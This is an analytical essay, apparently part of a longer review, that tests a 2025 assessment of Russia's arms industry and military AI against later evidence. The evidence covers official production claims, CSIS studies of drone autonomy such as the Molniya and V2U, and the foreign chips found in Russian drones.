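Official Russian figures for 2026 show very large increases for military equipment other than drones. Sukhorukov (2026) reported in the Russian magazine *Profil* that, according to Putin on September 18, munitions output had grown 22-fold since the invasion began, radar deliveries almost fivefold and armored vehicle deliveries 2.5-fold. In August, a deputy defense minister said that deliveries of all weapons and equipment had risen fivefold, according to Sputnik's *Arms, Military Equipment Deliveries Increased Fivefold Since 2022* (2026).

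These are government claims, and they give multiples instead of numbers of weapons. The munitions figure is especially hard to interpret. It includes precision missiles, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026), but if it also counts ordinary ammunition, it could rise greatly without many more missiles being made. The category is so broad that it may also include drones that explode on impact. Still, the claims would have to be greatly exaggerated for output to have changed as little as Boulègue wrote.

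Putin claimed a smaller increase for armor, 2.5-fold over the whole war. Mishustin had already claimed a tripling in 2023 alone, so Putin's figure suggests little or no growth since then. The two figures may not be comparable, because Mishustin was describing production and Putin deliveries. But a plateau would fit Facon's account of dwindling Soviet stores.

Other evidence indicates that the OPK is near its limits. The Moscow Times (2025) reported in December that a shipyard in Rybinsk had begun laying off workers because it lacked new contracts, and that the microelectronics group Angstrem was in financial difficulty. At least 34 people had faced criminal charges over unfulfilled defense contracts since the invasion. In September 2026, *Putino karinis variklis gęsta*, an article on the Lithuanian news site 15min, used Russian government statistics to argue that arms makers had reached the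 limit of their capacity.

In *Russia's military-industrial complex*, Golts (2026) likewise concluded that the existing system of arms production had peaked and that Soviet stockpiles were nearly exhausted. He thinks Putin must now either build specialized arms plants or return to a Soviet-style mobilization economy.

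## Drones without autonomy: his 2025 judgment and the evidence since

Drones are the main exception to Boulègue's account of industrial decline. In his July 2025 paper, he writes that import substitution failed in most sectors affected by the war but worked for drones and some artillery ammunition. He also lists drone makers among the firms that coped best with wartime demand and credits Russia with "tremendous progress" in uncrewed systems since the 2008 war with Georgia.

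He is much less impressed by Russian autonomy. In his view, Russia is robotizing its forces more than it is pursuing "genuine autonomy through AI-enabled systems". He writes that human operators remotely control the systems Russia has deployed, and that Russian discussions of autonomy still assume a human in the loop. He argues that this is partly because autonomous systems would require a technological leap that Russia is unlikely to make under current conditions.

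According to Boulègue, military researchers are putting considerable effort into AI for electronic warfare, uncrewed systems, command and cyber operations, mainly through ERA. He expects AI to strengthen existing weapons more than replace them. He thinks shortages of advanced chips, specialists and money will hold the work back, although he grants that the war is giving Russia valuable operational experience.

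### Old sources for a new war

Some of these claims rest on sources that predate the full-scale invasion. Boulègue cites Bendett's 2021 chapter for the claim about remote control. His source for the claim that humans will stay in the loop is an April 2020 RIA Novosti article, an odd choice given its headline, "terminators will replace human soldiers". He supports the claim about the shortage of money with a 2018 Brookings article, published the year before Russia approved its national AI strategy.

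His view that AI will add to existing weapons is based on a more recent source, a chapter in the 2024 report he co-wrote. He also knew of newer research on the rest of his judgment. He cites a 2023 commentary by Katarzyna Zysk on Russian military AI in wartime elsewhere in the paper, but does not use it in his pages on drones and AI.

The claims could still have been right, and other specialists held similar views at the time. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who studies military AI at CSIS, said that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine. Nover reported her view in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, though that interview was mainly about Ukraine's own capabilities. A year later, Bondar concluded that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

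### What the CSIS studies confirm

That conclusion comes from Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026). A companion study, CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, covers the software that commanders and drone crews use. Both draw on official Russian material and on more than 150 Telegram channels where engineers, volunteers and military developers discuss their work. The drone study also uses interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and a Ukrainian military intelligence database of parts from recovered weapons.

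Telegram can reveal systems that the Russian government has not announced, but developers may exaggerate what they have built. The evidence from wreckage comes from one side in the war, but a missing radio or a foreign chip is easier to verify than a company's description of its software.

The studies strongly support Boulègue on robotization. A deputy head of Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces, a branch established in 2025, said drones now carry out up to 80 percent of fire missions. The branch's leading formation is Rubicon, a center founded in August 2024 whose operators fight and train others.

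They also show how much of this activity still depends on people. CSIS describes Russian drone operations as having "human-centric control with limited autonomy". One example is Glaz/Groza, a set of programs that links drones to artillery. The drone operator marks a target on the screen, and the software works out its coordinates and sends them to a colleague's tablet, which calculates how to aim the guns. An officer then passes the instructions to the crew. After the first round lands, the operator marks the impact and the software corrects the aim.

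This has cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to a few minutes. It is close to the automated system that Connolly and Boulègue said Russia wanted in 2018, although it apparently came from developers outside the big state programs. The gain comes from automating calculations and messages, while a person still finds the target.

The state's own command systems have done worse. In early 2025, Russian military scholars estimated that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones. That August, Defense Minister Belousov announced a battlefield information system called Svod, with field trials due in the fall. CSIS could not tell whether it was new or a reworked version of earlier failed projects.

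Russian military writers mostly want AI to help commanders make decisions, for instance by forecasting losses or suggesting courses of action, not to decide for them. This matches Boulègue's view of AI as an addition to existing methods. But Russian assessments rate the armed forces' image-recognition technology at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, compared with 1 to 3 for text-analysis software. A drone that finds its own targets needs image recognition far more than text analysis, so the leap Boulègue thought unlikely was smaller than he suggested.

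### The final approach

Boulègue's description of Russian drones is most clearly out of date on the last part of an attack. Jamming can break the link between pilot and drone before the drone reaches its target, and Russian developers have responded by having software fly the rest of the way.

The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing attack drone that volunteers first built in garages. The state later paid to expand production. The operator chooses a target and locks onto it. Onboard software then follows the target through the camera and steers the drone toward it, even if jamming cuts the link. The software tracks a moving object that stands out from its background, but does not identify it as a tank or a truck.

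According to Bondar, every mass-produced version of the Molniya has basic AI functions. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, the loitering munition that Rostec had tested in Syria. The original Molniya reportedly cost around $300, while estimates for the Lancet are commonly about $50,000. Boulègue could have taken this development into account, because a Russian article Bondar cites already described the Molniya as a drone with AI in October 2024.

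The evidence on the Lancet is more mixed. One operator said in an interview that an AI aid called "Ira" takes over during the final approach, even against fast-moving armored vehicles. But when the Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, publicized a strike on a Ukrainian naval drone, Ukrainian specialists thought the flight path in the footage looked more like human steering.

An unnamed defense industry source told the state agency TASS in August 2025 that all new drone models in the combat zone had automatic target locking, according to Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. It is hard to believe an anonymous source in state media that every new model has it, but the Molniya shows that the feature is common.

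Russia's larger drones fit Boulègue's description better. Kronshtadt, which makes the Orion, has advertised AI assistance and drone swarms since 2021. Ukrainian specialists who examined recovered Orions found they lacked the advanced onboard computing these functions usually require, and Bondar found no confirmed use of the swarms. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Based on Boulègue's work on the OPK, one would expect this kind of failure, in which a state-dependent firm promises more than it can build.

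### The V2U, function by function

The V2U is a more serious challenge to his judgment. It is a small drone that can carry a warhead of up to three kilograms for roughly 40 to 60 kilometers, and it is the one Bondar thinks has probably fought with full autonomy. That conclusion is stronger for some of the drone's functions than for others.

**Navigation.** The V2U can navigate without satellite signals by using its own sensors. Drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 also carried mobile-network modems, which could have linked them to an operator. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. The evidence for autonomy is strongest here, since nobody can steer a drone in flight without a link to it. People presumably still set the mission before launch.

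**Target recognition.** Examiners found an Nvidia computing module that can analyze video on board the drone. The drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available object detector trained to pick out vehicles, infrastructure and people. The hardware is well documented, but the software's performance is not. Bondar gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often the drone would mistake a civilian van for a military one. Bondar also writes that the drone relies on contrast, shape and motion instead of classifying objects, which is puzzling because YOLOv5 is designed to classify them.

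An attack drone with no link has to fly its final approach by itself. But Ukrainian experts also describe a reconnaissance version, which carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute. Bondar does not specify which version lacked modems. A reconnaissance drone could store its pictures and bring them back, so a missing modem proves an autonomous attack only if the drone was armed.

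The evidence is weakest on whether the drones make the decision to strike. Bondar's main example is a reported incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. If they did this without an operator, software made the decision that Boulègue said Russia still left to people. But the incident happened before Ukraine recovered any of the versions without modems, so an operator may have been in contact with the drones and ordered the attack.

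Bondar also suggests that V2Us coordinate by recognizing markings on each other's wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference. The report's summary says Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, while its introduction treats the arrival of such weapons as established. "Likely" is more accurate, because the later V2Us appear able to attack without a person's approval but no published case firmly shows one doing so.

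### What counts as autonomy

Boulègue never defines "genuine autonomy", and much of the apparent disagreement depends on what he meant. If he meant autonomy as the Pentagon defines it for weapons, his description would still cover most of the Russian drones discussed here. The Molniya, for example, does not meet that definition because its operator selects the target.

If autonomy instead describes particular functions, the Molniya has it during the final approach. Calling the drone remotely controlled leaves out the part of the flight that makes it hard to jam. The functional definition seems more useful for describing the war because it explains why the same electronic defenses can stop one drone and fail against another. Bondar similarly writes that Russia has achieved "functional independence at the tactical edge" but not comprehensive autonomy. The two analysts are therefore fairly close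 on the Molniya, though they disagree about the V2U under either definition.

"Human in the loop" has the same problem. A person approves each Molniya strike but cannot call it off if jamming then cuts the link. Russian policy gives little reason to expect that people will keep even this much control. A draft AI law that the government released for public discussion in March 2026 exempts defense and security. The state armament program for 2027 to 2036, which Russia finalized in December 2025, calls for AI in uncrewed systems, command systems and strategic nuclear forces, according to Sokolov.

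### Chips, borrowed models and people

Boulègue was right that Russian military AI depends on foreign hardware. Bondar identified 705 parts relevant to AI in the Ukrainian database of components from recovered drones. Companies headquartered in the United States made 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory units and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the total.

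Bondar's figures include every processor that could theoretically support AI, and many of them may have performed simpler tasks. The figures also show who made a part, not who sold it to Russia. An American chip can arrive through China or Hong Kong, which Bondar considers the main route for such components.

Sanctions have not kept suitable computers out of Russian drones. Besides the V2U, Ukrainian examiners found Nvidia modules in a Shahed-136 attack drone and a ZALA reconnaissance drone. The modules are small commercial products, much easier to obtain and move than the equipment in a large data center.

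Russia also wants the larger machines that companies use to train AI models. In December 2025 the Russian firm Delta Computers presented a server that can hold up to 20 Nvidia H200 processors, which exporters may not sell to Russia. The company's founder had admitted in May that it still relied on foreign chips. Sokolov describes the hardware as smuggled but does not trace a shipment, and the server's specifications do not show how many processors the company has obtained.

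The evidence of trade through India is more specific. Bondar cites 2024 reporting that Indian companies, including drug makers, had shipped Russia servers with about $300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other advanced computing components. India has not joined the sanctions, so its law allowed such exports. Russia is far from producing its own alternative. According to Sokolov, Russian industry hopes that by 2030 it will have mastered a generation of chips that dates from 2011.

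Boulègue gave less attention to software that Russia can download. Developers abroad publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can run and adapt on their own computers. Russian engineers can therefore adapt an existing image-recognition model instead of building one from scratch. The V2U's reported object detector is a good example of this.

The evidence that the Russian military uses language models is weaker. The summary of the CSIS command study states that Russian developers are adapting Mistral, Qwen and Llama models for the armed forces. But the body of the study presents this only as a prediction, and reports that the military has no certified AI tools for text analysis in operational use.

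Boulègue's concern about specialists also seems to matter less for drones than for the OPK as a whole. Volunteers built the Molniya without a state design bureau. The government's target is for universities to produce 15,500 AI specialists a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022. It has made more concrete progress in using the combat experience that Boulègue mentioned. In 2025 the defense ministry began building databases of drone footage and strike results, with each video linked to the operator who flew the mission. Instructors can use them to follow a pilot's progress, and developers to train AI.

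Chip shortages may still limit how many of the more capable drones Russia can make. Bondar gives no production figures for the V2U, which needs a much better computer than a basic Molniya. If Russia can build only small numbers of V2Us, Boulègue was wrong about whether it could field an autonomous drone but largely right about what most of its forces would fly.
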